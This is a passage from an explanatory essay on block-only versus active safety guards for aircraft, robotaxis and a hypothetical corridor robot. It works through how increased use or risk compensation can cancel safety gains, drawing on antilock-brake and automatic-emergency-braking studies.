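|---|---|---|
| Lion Air and Qantas | Ignored the false reading | Yes, since the reading couldn't have moved the aircraft |
| Cruise | Stayed stopped | Yes, if it blocked all movement after a collision |
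| Waymo and school buses | Stayed stopped | Yes, if it correctly recognised the bus's signals |
| Uber | Braked | No |
| Waymo and the flood | Stopped | No |
| F-16 with an unconscious pilot | Pulled up | No, but Auto GCAS did this |

A guard that can only block is enough when the machine is already in a safe state and has to stay there. If the guard's sensor gives a false alarm, the machine loses time but doesn't do anything new. The Cruise car and the Waymo cars at school buses had already stopped, so they are the strongest case for this kind of guard. Removing the software's power to lower the nose of the two aircraft would have prevented these accidents, but it would also have removed the software's protection when the angle of attack really was too high.

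When a machine is already moving towards danger, a guard has to do more than forbid actions. Forbidding the Uber car to accelerate wouldn't have helped Herzberg. Stopping isn't always safe or possible either, since a car that halts in a fast freeway lane may be hit from behind and an aircraft can't stop in flight. A guard for these machines needs the power to steer, brake or climb, so the harm from a false alarm, K, can no longer be treated as zero.

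### How much extra use cancels the gain?

Even a guard that works perfectly well on each trip can lead to more harm if the owners add enough trips. In the corridor, the detector cuts harm per trip from 0.10 to 0.005 for a robot that always went fast. The number of trips that cancels this gain is

0.10 / 0.005 = 20 times as many as before

The margin is smaller if the robot was more careful to begin with:

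| Robot's behaviour before | Harm per trip before | Increase in trips that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Always fast | 0.10 | 20 times as many |
| Fast on half of trips | 0.05 | 10 times as many |
| Fast on one trip in five | 0.02 | 4 times as many |
| Fast on one trip in 20 | 0.005 | There is no gain to cancel |
| Always slow | 0 | There is no gain to cancel |

If other things change too, it can take far fewer than twenty times as many trips to cancel the safety gain. Suppose people stop looking out for the robot because they know it has a detector, and are now in its way on 30% of trips instead of 10%. Harm per trip triples to 0.015, and fewer than seven times as many trips are enough to cancel the gain. If the owners also double the robot's top speed, and the harm from each pass rises fourfold with the energy of a collision, it takes only about 1.7 times as many trips.

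Using the robot in new places can have a similar effect. If the detector misses 25% of people in a dimly lit corridor, each trip there adds 0.025 units of harm, assuming people are present just as often. It would take fewer than four of these trips per original trip to cancel the gain.

Real systems get used more as they improve. Waymo's recalls covered 3,067 vehicles in December 2025 and 4,488 in November 2026, a rise of 46%, although the two recalls didn't cover exactly the same types of vehicle. If each vehicle drove as much as before, harm per mile would have to fall by about a third to keep total harm from rising. Claude Code works for longer without interruption in auto mode, which gives it more opportunities to make mistakes.

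More use reduces harm overall, however, when robotaxi trips replace more dangerous trips by human drivers. The calculation for the corridor assumes that the extra trips are new rather than replacements.

### Do people take more risks when they feel safer?

*Risk compensation* is the tendency to behave less carefully when a safety measure makes an activity feel less dangerous. The best-known test involved antilock brakes, which sense when a wheel is about to lock and release the brake slightly so that the driver can keep steering. In the early 1980s, researchers in Munich randomly assigned taxi drivers to cars with or without antilock brakes. The two groups had about the same overall crash rate, though they had different types of crashes. An earlier analysis of crash records had predicted that severe crashes would fall by 10 to 15% if every car in Germany had antilock brakes.

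The researchers also studied the drivers' behavior, and suggested that some paid less attention because they felt safer. Random assignment makes the study stronger evidence than a comparison of people who chose different cars. But equal crash rates could mean that the brakes prevented some types of crash and made others more likely for technical reasons. The results also come from taxi drivers in one city more than 40 years ago.

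Later studies reached different conclusions. Purdue University describes an analysis that followed the same Washington State drivers for five years from 1992, while airbags and antilock brakes became common. It found that changes in driving were enough to cancel the modest benefits of both. In a study for NHTSA, people borrowed instrumented cars for two months, one with antilock brakes and one without. The type of brakes made no significant difference to speed, acceleration, following distance or overtaking. That study measured behaviour directly, but it used only six cars, so it could have missed a small change.

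Some safety measures probably provoke more risk compensation than others. *An investigation of behavioural adaptation to airbags and antilock brakes* (1997), a study of taxi drivers, noted that researchers knew little about which features of a measure provoke it. It may depend partly on whether drivers can use the improvement to get something they want. Adaptive cruise control makes it easier to hold a high speed, and drivers in the IIHS study were more likely to speed with it on. Automatic emergency braking offers less temptation, because most drivers rarely notice it and few would want to rely on a sudden emergency stop.

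The field results for automatic emergency braking are much better than the Munich results for antilock brakes. MITRE's *Largest Automatic Emergency Braking Study Finds Systems Improving Over Time* (2025) describes a project by car manufacturers and the US government that combined data on 98 million vehicles with police reports of 21.2 million crashes. According to NHTSA, cars with the system had 49% fewer crashes into the back of another vehicle. MITRE's *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness* shows that the reduction grew from 46% for 2015–2017 models to 52% for 2021–2023 models.

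Drivers weren't randomly assigned to these cars, so some of the difference may have other causes. But the figures come from real crashes, so they already include the effect of any drivers who followed the car in front more closely because they trusted the brakes. If this happened, it didn't come close to cancelling the benefit.

The benefit for people outside cars is much smaller. Versions of the system that also detect pedestrians reduced frontal crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and others outside vehicles by 9%. If these reductions apply to every mile driven, people would have to drive almost twice as far to cancel the gain in rear-end crashes, but only about 10% further to cancel the gain for people outside cars.
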